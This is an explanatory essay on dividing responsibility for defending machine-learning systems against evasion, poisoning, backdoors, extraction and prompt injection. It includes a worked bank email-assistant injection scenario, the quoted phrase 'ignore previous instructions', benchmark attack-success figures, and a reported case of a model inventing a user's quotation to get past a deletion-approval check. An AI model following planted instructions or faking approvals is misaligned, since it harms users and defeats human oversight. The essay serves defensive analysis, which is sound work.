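# Who is responsible for defending machine-learning systems against attack

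## The attacks, the parties and what responsibility means

A machine-learning system works from patterns in data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from old emails what spam looks like, and a chatbot learns from a huge body of text how sentences tend to continue. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system misbehave or leak information by manipulating its inputs, training data or components. Stealing the password to the server that runs a model is a matter for conventional computer security.

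No one is obviously responsible for defending a machine-learning system against adversarial attack. The company that trains a model seldom runs all the services that use it, and the company that runs a service often cannot see what went into the training. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) raised the question with other researchers in a short paper, *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, and answered it mainly by profession, naming data scientists, network security staff and software developers, among others. They set aside attacks on training data because these happen before a system goes into service. They also judged that adversarial attacks did not yet call for much beyond standard cybersecurity practice, though they expected the threat to grow. The question has since widened to how organisations should divide responsibility among themselves, as well as how professions within one organisation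 should.

### The main attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. In one well-known case, image-recognition systems read altered stop signs as speed limit signs. An attacker who knows a model's inner workings can calculate which small changes will mislead it most. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and try that input on the real target, since inputs that fool one model often fool another. Much real evasion is cruder. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as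 part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to teach its spam filter to let later malicious messages through. Both systems kept learning from material that strangers supplied. Models that learn from public web data have a related weakness, because even an attacker with little money could gain control of a fraction of a public dataset.

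A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. BadNets (2017), the first published backdoor attack of this type, targeted image classifiers. It added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a category of the attacker's choice. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch in that category. Tests on ordinary pictures would show little wrong. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning training data, but a supplier who controls the training code or the model's parameters can also plant one directly. Some backdoors survive when someone downloads a model and retrains its last few layers on clean data to adapt it.

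Prompt injection arrived with language models. An attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user or operator. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text. The attacker can type the instructions directly into the model or, in the indirect form, leave them in a web page, document or email that the model later reads while working for someone else, who is often the one harmed. For example, a malicious message could make a model inside an email program forward private mail to the attacker, or send copies of the message to everyone in the address book, like a computer worm.

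In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a model and studies its answers, and may recover details of its design and parameters or passages of its training data. Learning only that a certain person's record was in the training data can also do harm. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, for example, this reveals the person's diagnosis. Imitating a model can also help an attacker evade it. Researchers trained a model to imitate the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint, and used what they learned from it to get past the real system.

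### The parties

Researchers discover attacks and devise defences. They work in universities, companies and government institutes.

A vendor is an organisation that supplies a model, tool or AI product to others, and a model developer is a vendor that trains the model itself. Other vendors sell computing power, ready-made assistants, security filters, and connectors, which are programs that let a model read a mailbox or query a database. An operator is an organisation that deploys an AI system in its own business or service. End users are the operator's staff and customers who use the system. Governments operate AI systems and also make rules, fund research and publish guidance. The last group is people who never use a system but whose data or money it handles.

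One organisation can hold several of these roles. If a bank downloads an open model (one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to use), fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own correspondence, and then runs it, the bank is an operator. It has also taken on part of a developer's work and some of a developer's exposure. Someone could poison the correspondence, and the finished model could leak passages from customers' letters. If the bank then licenses the tool to smaller banks, it becomes a vendor as well. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* counts those who adapt a model as developers, according to the summary in Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier*. A bank that rents access to a hosted model and changes nothing in it has far less to guard, but it can also inspect far less.

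Research overlaps with the other roles in the same way. The NIST vocabulary has authors from two governments, a university and Cisco, which sells network and security products.

### Three senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety because that was his job. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense that he caused it, though he said the storm was responsible. Later philosophers refined Hart's distinctions. For example, *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) separates six concepts and traces many disputes about responsibility to confusion between them.

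Three senses of responsibility matter most for defence against attack: who is able to act, who ought to act, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. The division comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts that drew on Hart and Vincent.

To act, a party needs skill, money and access. Even a bank with excellent engineers cannot retrain a model that runs on another company's servers.

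A party's duties depend on its role. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for judging whether such a duty is sensible. It should be stated clearly, suit the context, be within the holder's capability given the support available, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. Porter and colleagues give the example of designers who unrealistically expect a driver to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle. A rule that bank clerks must spot instructions that are invisible on their screens would also fail the capability criterion. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, lists three failures in assigning duties, drawn from earlier work: nobody has the task, two parties both have it, or nobody has told the party that has it.

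Deciding whose failure lets the harm happen is harder, because several omissions usually combine. Porter and colleagues treat an actor as causally responsible for an event if it was one of the causes, even if it was neither the only one nor the most important. They suggest a test known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it.

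The NESS test is useful where two parties can each blame the other. Suppose a vendor never built a setting that makes an assistant ask before it sends data outside the company, and the operator never opens the settings page. The vendor can argue that the operator would not have switched the setting on, and the operator can argue that there was no setting to switch on. Under a simple test, an omission is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, so neither omission counts. Under NESS both are causes, because either one, together with the attack, was enough for the data to leak.

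The three senses of responsibility can apply to three different parties. In the wig fraud, ID.me was the party that could improve its face recognition. The public agency that pays unemployment benefits surely ought to make sure the money reaches the right people, but it could not change ID.me's model. If an agency official approved a payment because of a false identity check, that approval helped cause the loss, even though the official may have had no way to notice anything wrong. Whether a court would make any of them pay is a separate question with its own rules.

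### A bank's email assistant

A bank's customer service staff might use an AI assistant to handle email. In this example, the bank's engineers build the assistant on a language model that a vendor trains and hosts, and they link it to the bank's mailbox and account records through a connector from another company. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or querying a database, as well as producing text.

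A message arrives from a customer's address. The visible text is a question about a card fee, but the message also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up several other customers' account details and send them to an outside address. The sender may be a dishonest customer or someone who has broken into an honest customer's mailbox, and the assistant cannot distinguish between them. It passes the whole message, including the hidden text, to the model, which follows the instructions and requests the account records. The connector has permission to read all customers' records and fetches the ones requested. The assistant then sends the email without anyone at the bank reading it first.

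The attacker is the wrongdoer. Many others, though, had some chance of preventing the leak.

| Party | Its part in the example | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains and hosts the model | Train the model to disregard instructions in the material it reads, or screen that material for them |
| Connector vendor | Links the model to the mailbox and the records | Offer permissions that cover only the account of the customer who wrote |
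| Vendor of the bank's mail filter | Screens incoming messages | Flag or remove invisible text |
| The bank's engineers | Built the assistant | Block messages to unknown addresses, or hold them until a person approves |
| The bank's managers | Chose the vendors and approved the launch | Ask for test results, or give the assistant less access |
| The bank's staff | Use the assistant every day | Stop a strange outgoing message, if the assistant shows it to them |
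| The customer whose address appears | Owns the mailbox | Protect it better, if someone broke into it |
| Researchers | Study models and connectors of this type | Find the weakness and report it before an attacker uses it |
| Government | Supervises banks and makes rules for AI products | Require tests or limits on access before launch |

These measures differ considerably in cost and reliability, and some depend on others. For example, the bank can use narrow permissions only if the connector vendor provides them. The customers whose details leaked do not appear in the table. They may never have written to the assistant or known it existed, and they could have done nothing to prevent the leak.

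Few people had any system like this one when Gupta and Dasgupta wrote in 2021, but millions did by late 2026. On 21 October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, the company's personal agent, since its release on 8 September. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that the agent browses the web, sends email, books travel and shops, with an average purchase of more than $200. Zuckerberg said a quarter of those who had adopted Muse used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

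The parties in the bank example have counterparts here. Meta supplies and runs the agent, the payment company Stripe handles purchases, and Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for secure dealings between personal and business agents. The bank had engineers who could narrow the assistant's access and managers who could question the vendors, but a person who sets up an agent at home usually has neither and so depends almost entirely on what those companies have built.

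## Which party can stop which attack

An attacker can interfere with a machine-learning system at several points between the input and the final action, and defending each one takes different skills. In 2021, Gupta and Dasgupta listed six of these points and matched each with a defence and the professions that should provide it. Their list, in plainer words, was:

| Attack point | What the attacker does | Defence | Professions |
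|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Alters the object or data that the system will examine | Preprocessing, which cleans or simplifies the input before it reaches the model | Software and systems developers |
| Sensor or other device | Tampers with the camera or other equipment that captures the input | Testing for reliability | Operations staff |
| Communication channel | Changes data on its way to or from the model | Network defences and cryptography | Network and IT security staff |
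| Server | Breaks into the machine that runs the model | Intrusion detection and access control | Network and IT security staff |
| Model | Plants a backdoor before the model goes into service | Formal methods, which are mathematical checks on the model's behaviour | Data scientists |
| Repeated queries | Learns from the answers where the model's decision changes | Models that keep learning and changing | Data scientists and network staff |

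Their examples mostly concern images, and they assigned defence work to professions without asking which organisation employs the people in them. When a company rents its model from a vendor, the data scientists and the network staff may work for different firms.

### From the camera to the answer

Suppose a bank opens accounts online by comparing a passport photo with a video of the new customer's face, filmed on their own phone. An impostor can alter the input with a wig, make-up or a printed pattern. Subtle patterns tend to fail in the physical world because printing and surroundings cancel them out, so the impostor usually needs a fairly large change. The bank's developers can preprocess each picture, for example by compressing it or smoothing out fine detail. Gupta and Dasgupta thought preprocessing was almost the only defence suitable for a system already in service. But smoothing can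 remove detail that the model needs to recognise honest customers, and the filter stays the same while attackers change their methods.

A sticker on a camera lens can add a misleading pattern to every picture. Operations staff can inspect the cameras in the bank's branches, but they cannot inspect a phone in someone's home, and in online banking the attacker often owns the phone that takes the picture.

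Defending the connection and the server is a job for conventional security. An attacker who controls the connection can replace the picture or change the answer from "no match" to "match", so they have little need to fool the model. One who controls the server can also disable the defences. Gupta and Dasgupta kept these two points on the list because an attacker with only partial control might still have to rely on small changes to the data.

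They were more worried about backdoors in the model itself, because the people who run a model usually cannot see how it works inside. They suggested comparing the model's answers with those of other AI systems and testing it thoroughly and often. But the tester does not know which trigger to look for. If the trigger is a patch of four by four pixels, each black or white, there are 65,536 possible patterns. In a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, the patch could sit in 625 positions, which makes about 41 million combinations. Larger pictures, colours and triggers made of words add many more.

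Whoever runs the model can look for the traces that repeated queries leave. The bank sees the queries that reach its own service, while a vendor that hosts the model for many customers may see the same attacker target several of them. Neither sees the repeated queries if the attacker practises on a different model and relies on the result carrying over. Gupta and Dasgupta called the use of repeated queries an adaptive attack, but "adaptive attacker" now usually means one who knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. Published defences often fail against such attackers.

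### What only the model's trainer can do

In adversarial training, data scientists generate attack inputs, attach the correct answers and train the model on them. Only someone who can change the model's parameters can do this. For a hosted model, that means the developer, however skilled the bank's staff are. The method can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. It also has to be repeated when new attacks appear, and every copy in service then needs an update. A bank that runs its own copy of an open model could do the training itself, but it would then have to maintain its own version.

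Gupta and Dasgupta left out poisoning, but an operator has reason to care about it because its effects appear after deployment. Poisoning adds an attack point before all the others. The defence is to check where the training data came from, remove suspicious items and limit how much any one source contributes. This work falls to the data engineers and data scientists at the organisation that trains the model.

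A system card is a report that a developer publishes on its tests of a new model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it used several methods to clean and filter the training data, including removing duplicates and sorting material with automatic classifiers. Such steps have many purposes, and catching planted material is at most one of them. A bank that rents the model cannot repeat or check this work because it does not have the data. It can ask the vendor about the work and test the finished model, but backdoors are hard to find by testing.

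But if the bank fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence, only the bank can screen the letters, because the developer cannot tell which are genuine.

### What only the operator can do

The systems that Gupta and Dasgupta discussed, before language-model agents were common, produced an answer, such as "stop sign", and their list of attack points ended with that answer. An agent also reads new material while it works and acts on it, which adds two attack points. An attacker can plant instructions in the emails, web pages and tool results that the agent reads, and can exploit the agent's permissions.

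The operator has the main defences against misuse of permissions, because these defences depend on knowledge of the business. A vendor can supply a setting that limits which records an agent may open, but only the bank knows which records the agent needs to answer a question about a card fee. Setting such limits is work for software engineers and IT security staff, and it resembles the access control that Gupta and Dasgupta recommended for servers.

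The operator can also require human approval before certain actions. The staff who give it need enough time and information to judge each action. A clerk who approves hundreds of routine replies a day may stop reading them closely, so it makes sense to reserve approval for unusual or costly actions.

The approval must also reach the system by a route that the model cannot use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model got past a check requiring the user's explicit approval for a deletion by inventing a quotation from the user. No attacker was involved, and behaviour of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. But if a model can invent an approval to finish its task, a prompt injection might make it do so too. A button that only a logged-in member of staff can press would be safer.

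Logging can show what happened in an attack and reveal an attacker who is still experimenting, but it does not stop the first attack. The vendor of a hosted model can log the model's inputs and outputs. The operator can connect those records with what happened next in its mailbox and databases.

### Why prompt injection may have no complete fix

Many security specialists first understood prompt injection by comparing it with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. A poorly written web page might paste whatever a visitor types in the "surname" box straight into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can then make the database reveal or change its records.

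Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the user's input, such as a surname, and sends the input separately. The database engine treats that input as a value, even if it looks like a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

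The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. Its analysis, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that language models have no equivalent of the gap. A developer might write "answer this customer's question", and the program then adds the customer's email. The model receives both as one series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. It processes the developer's tokens and the customer's in the same way.

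Developers can put markers around the email to label it as data, and can train the model to prioritise instructions outside the markers. Both measures help, but the model learns only a tendency to respect the markers, whereas a database engine enforces the separation between instructions and data every time. An email with unusual wording may still overcome that tendency, so David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. OpenAI had made a similar admission in December, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This argument is about current language models, and might not apply to a future design with separate channels for instructions and data.

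David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should plan for the attack to succeed sometimes and limit what a successful attack can do.

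### Controls outside the model

The NCSC therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst result would be. They should then restrict the system's actions with ordinary program code, which applies the same rule regardless of what the model has read. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a model that is reading a stranger's email should have no tools that the bank would refuse to give the stranger.

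Filters are a lower priority. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is a weak defence because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also tells buyers to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. Operators should log enough to notice suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. They should also watch for failed attempts to use a tool, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. If the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology to use.

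David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Their approach constrains an agent's actions from outside the model. A follow-up paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, covers architectures for different situations.

In the bank's email assistant, for example, ordinary code could identify the customer from the sender's address and fetch only that customer's record. The model would draft a reply from the email and the record, and the code would send it to the address on file, even if the model's output specified a different one. Hidden text could still spoil the wording of the reply, but it could not change the recipient or give access to another customer's record.

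This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. If an honest customer asks the bank to send a statement to an accountant, an assistant that can choose any recipient could do it at once, but the restricted one would have to refuse or pass the request to a person. The more an agent's next step depends on what it has just read, the harder it is to fix the permitted steps in advance. Restrictions therefore take little away from an assistant that answers questions about fees, but they could remove much of the value of one that handles any customer request.

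### How well current models resist

Developers and security companies now publish figures on prompt injection. These figures depend heavily on where the attack enters the system, how many attempts the attacker gets and how hard the attacker has worked.

Attacks typed directly into a chat are the easiest to resist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of the direct attacks from the company's own automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The failure rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, so a bank that wants an email assistant learns little from the chat figure.

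Attackers can try again after a failure, so the number of attempts matters. In tests that VentureBeat reported in 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have passed 85% within ten attempts. The slower rise suggests that the model was weak in some situations and quite resistant in others, so an operator may not learn much about its own case from an average success rate.

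Later models resist known attacks much better. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark of indirect prompt injection together with model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer in the comparison, the success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%.

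Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic itself warns that a model can do well on a fixed set and remain vulnerable to new approaches. It also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks, and a browser test with attacks that first succeeded against an older Claude model. The results for Fable 5.1 varied greatly:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | Successful attempts with them | Scenarios breached, without and with |
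|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The extra safeguards include probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both checks. Gupta and Dasgupta cited earlier research showing that several weak defences do not necessarily make a strong one. Anthropic's two checks have the advantage of examining different things, and together they stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in this test. But an attacker can try to fool a classifier too, so these checks are less certain to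 work than a fixed rule in ordinary code.

In the coding tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Without probes, 2.68% of attempts by the earlier Shade attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5, compared with 90.93% by the stronger one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic describes this as a stress test, because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well. That is more reassuring for a bank with an unusual, private system than for users of a popular assistant, since an attacker can get a copy of the assistant and practise on it.

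Another of Anthropic's safeguards is a classifier that can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, if it suspects the request could help with hacking. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An operator that chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to attack would have had the older model answering much of its coding work. The operator could have done little about this, because the vendor controls the routing.

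Tests by outsiders also give less flattering results. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. Within five attempts, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. They succeeded in 91.4% of cases against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, just as developers have an interest in showing that theirs are safe, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss. An operator cannot improve the model itself, but it can reduce its risk considerably by choosing a more resistant one.

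The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a later set of 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attempts succeeded without the safeguards and none succeeded with them. These zero results therefore apply to the whole product and the particular attacks tested. A bank that connects the same model to its own software may not get the same protection, so it should ask the vendor which safeguards come with the model.

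### The bank's email assistant, layer by layer

In the bank example, a message with hidden text made the assistant look up other customers' details and send them to an outside address. The parties could have acted at several points along the message's path.

The vendor of the mail filter could have removed the white text on a white background, but the attacker could then have written the instructions visibly, perhaps disguised as a note from the bank's IT department. Staff might not have read the note, since the assistant handled the mail.

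The vendor could have trained the model to resist such instructions and added probes to inspect the email. If the model were as resistant as Fable 5.1 was on the Gray Swan benchmark, a single known attack might succeed once in a thousand attempts. But a bank cannot stop strangers from writing to it. At that rate, an attacker who sent a thousand messages would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming each message succeeded or failed independently. An attacker who had practised on a similar assistant might need far fewer messages.

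The connector's maker could have offered permissions limited to the account of the customer who sent the message. The model might still have followed the hidden instructions and requested other customers' records, but the connector would have blocked the request and prevented the leak. This applies the rule from Willison and Bista. The protection depends on knowing who wrote the message. If the attacker had broken into a customer's mailbox, the connector would have treated the attacker as that customer and released that customer's details.

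The bank could have switched such permissions on. If the connector did not offer them, the bank's engineers could have placed a small program between the model and the connector to check each request. They could also have allowed replies only to addresses on file. That would have stopped the assistant from sending data to any other address, but not to a customer's mailbox that the attacker already controlled. For sensitive details, the bank could have required customers to log in to its website, so that control of a mailbox would not be enough to see them.

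Human approval would help more with unusual replies, such as one that contains several account numbers, than with replies that look normal. For example, an attacker might make the assistant falsely tell a customer that a fee had been refunded, and a busy clerk might approve the message. Limits on records and recipients do not prevent this, because the assistant is writing to the right person about the right account.

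The bank could find failed attempts in its logs. A question about a card fee should not lead to requests for five other people's accounts, so if the security team saw the connector refuse those requests, it could block the sender and warn the vendors. If the bank could not accept the remaining risk, it could deny the assistant access to account records and limit it to general questions. Staff would then have to look up the customer's fee themselves.

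## Whether defence gets less than the threat warrants

Every protection in the bank example takes engineers' time, slows the service or makes the assistant less useful, so a sensible bank might leave some out. Low spending alone therefore does not show neglect. The claim that defence is under-resourced means that organisations spend less on it than the harm they could expect to prevent would justify.

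Suppose a leak through the assistant would cost the bank $2 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. A control that halves the chance is worth up to $10,000 a year, so the bank should not pay $50,000 for it. If the chance is 10%, the same control is worth up to $100,000 a year and is well worth buying at $50,000. Much of the disagreement about priority is about this probability, which nobody has measured well. The calculation also counts only the bank's losses, not its customers'.

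To judge whether defence gets less than the threat warrants, one would need to know what organisations spend on it, how often attacks cause loss, and how much a given defence reduces that loss. The evidence on all three is patchy.

### Two early surveys

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only three said they secured their machine-learning systems. According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The results section gives 22 out of 25, because it leaves out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction apparently counts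 those three as lacking tools.

Five of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of adversarial attacks. Six, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". That may have been a sound judgement about priorities in 2020, but other respondents were mistaken. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks, and one organisation that rented machine-learning services expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Organisations that rely on these assumptions will spend too little on defence without having weighed the risk.

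The sample was small and included no startups. Since 22 of the 28 organisations worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, it probably over-represented those with the most reason to care about attacks.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had seen someone get around an AI system or workflow, but only five of those described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Of the five attacks on machine learning, three were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases concerned image recognition in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.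 In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

About half of the respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought the likelihood was high or very high. Organisations had more protective measures in place if they had already experienced an attack, expected one, or had used AI for longer. Their size made no significant difference. Grosse and colleagues also tested whether size, sector or experience with AI predicted which organisations had experienced an attack, and found that none did. If organisations build defences after an attack and cannot predict who will suffer one, many will be unprepared the first time. However, the survey cannot establish whether attacks lead organisations to add defences, because an organisation with better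 monitoring will also notice more attacks.

Both surveys predate the wide use of agents. They show that organisations made little effort on defence and also had few attacks to report.

### Effort in 2026

The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). The 64% includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so once. Roughly a third have no such process. A single review is a weak safeguard for an agent, because an agent's exposure to attack changes whenever the vendor updates the model or someone connects a new tool.

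The survey measures whether a process exists, and a process can be anything from a month of testing to a form. Many of the checks may have little to do with attackers. When the Forum asked about generative AI, respondents' most common concern for 2026 was data leaks (34%), which staff can cause without an attacker, followed by advances in adversaries' capabilities (29%). Even so, the rise from 37% to 64% in one year suggests that organisations are not ignoring the problem. In the same survey, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

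The Forum's report also found that 77% of organisations use AI for cybersecurity, mostly to detect phishing and intrusions. This figure covers AI that protects other systems, so it does not measure spending on defending AI itself. These tools may also need protection, since a phishing detector is a model that attackers have good reason to evade.

Budget figures are scarcer, and these come from a company that sells protection against bots and fraud. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 300 enterprise leaders by that company, Arkose Labs. On average, they said 6% of their security budgets went to risks from AI agents, while 97% expected a material security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within 12 months. These figures are weak evidence that companies spend too little on defending their own agents, because an "agent-driven"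 incident could also be an attack by a criminal's agent on a company's website. In addition, 6% is too small a share only if agents account for more than about 6% of the loss that spending could prevent. A company whose main exposure is still stolen passwords and ransomware could be spending too much on agent risks at 6%.

Recent figures on staffing are harder to find than those on budget shares or review processes, and neither of those shows whether an organisation would assign people to the work. The Microsoft interviewers at least asked organisations that question.

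### Attacks that caused loss

When researchers demonstrate an attack, they show that it is possible. A criminal's attempt also shows that someone thinks the attack is worth trying. Only a successful attack gives the bank a figure to use in its calculation, and few successful attacks are on the public record.

Several of the known losses, including the wig fraud against ID.me, involve face recognition. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, describes a much larger one. A government tax system in China used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters stole photographs, used deepfakes to make them seem to respond like a live person, and obtained $77 million.

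To find real attacks, Raff and colleagues drew mainly on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the research organisation MITRE runs, and added well-known papers that called their attacks practical. Of their eight cases, the tax fraud is the only one for which they record stolen money. In another, researchers got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that it associated with harmless software. They told the company, which fixed the problem. Other cases were academic experiments, including a printed patch on a hat that confuses face recognition. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the corruption of Tay, which removed some of the most realistic cases.

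In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) got a similar result when they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues say they found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err.

A lack of recorded attacks is only moderate evidence of safety. A filter that misses a phishing page classifies it as an ordinary page, so the filter's owner may never learn of the failure. Attributing incidents to agents is also difficult. Only 26% of the leaders in the Arkose survey were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. But very large losses are hard to hide, so if attacks on machine learning had regularly cost companies tens of millions of dollars, more cases like the tax fraud would probably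 have surfaced.

### Prompt injection in the wild

Much more evidence of attempts against language models has appeared since late 2025. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injection on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The researchers first searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand. The first step mostly found harmless text, because articles that explain prompt injection contain examples of it.

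Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden text that tells an AI assistant to change its tone. Others asked assistants to recommend the site's business or told them to stay away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's machine. Google thought the file-deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work, and saw few signs of the advanced methods researchers had already published. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% from a low level between November 2025 and February 2026, but the search missed most social media and any attack with unusual wording.

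Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took a more pessimistic view a month earlier. Its *Fooling AI Agents* described web-based prompt injection as "actively weaponized" and listed 22 techniques found on real sites. The paper's main example is a scam page for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. This was attempted fraud, which is more serious than a prank. Yet Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad-checking agent.

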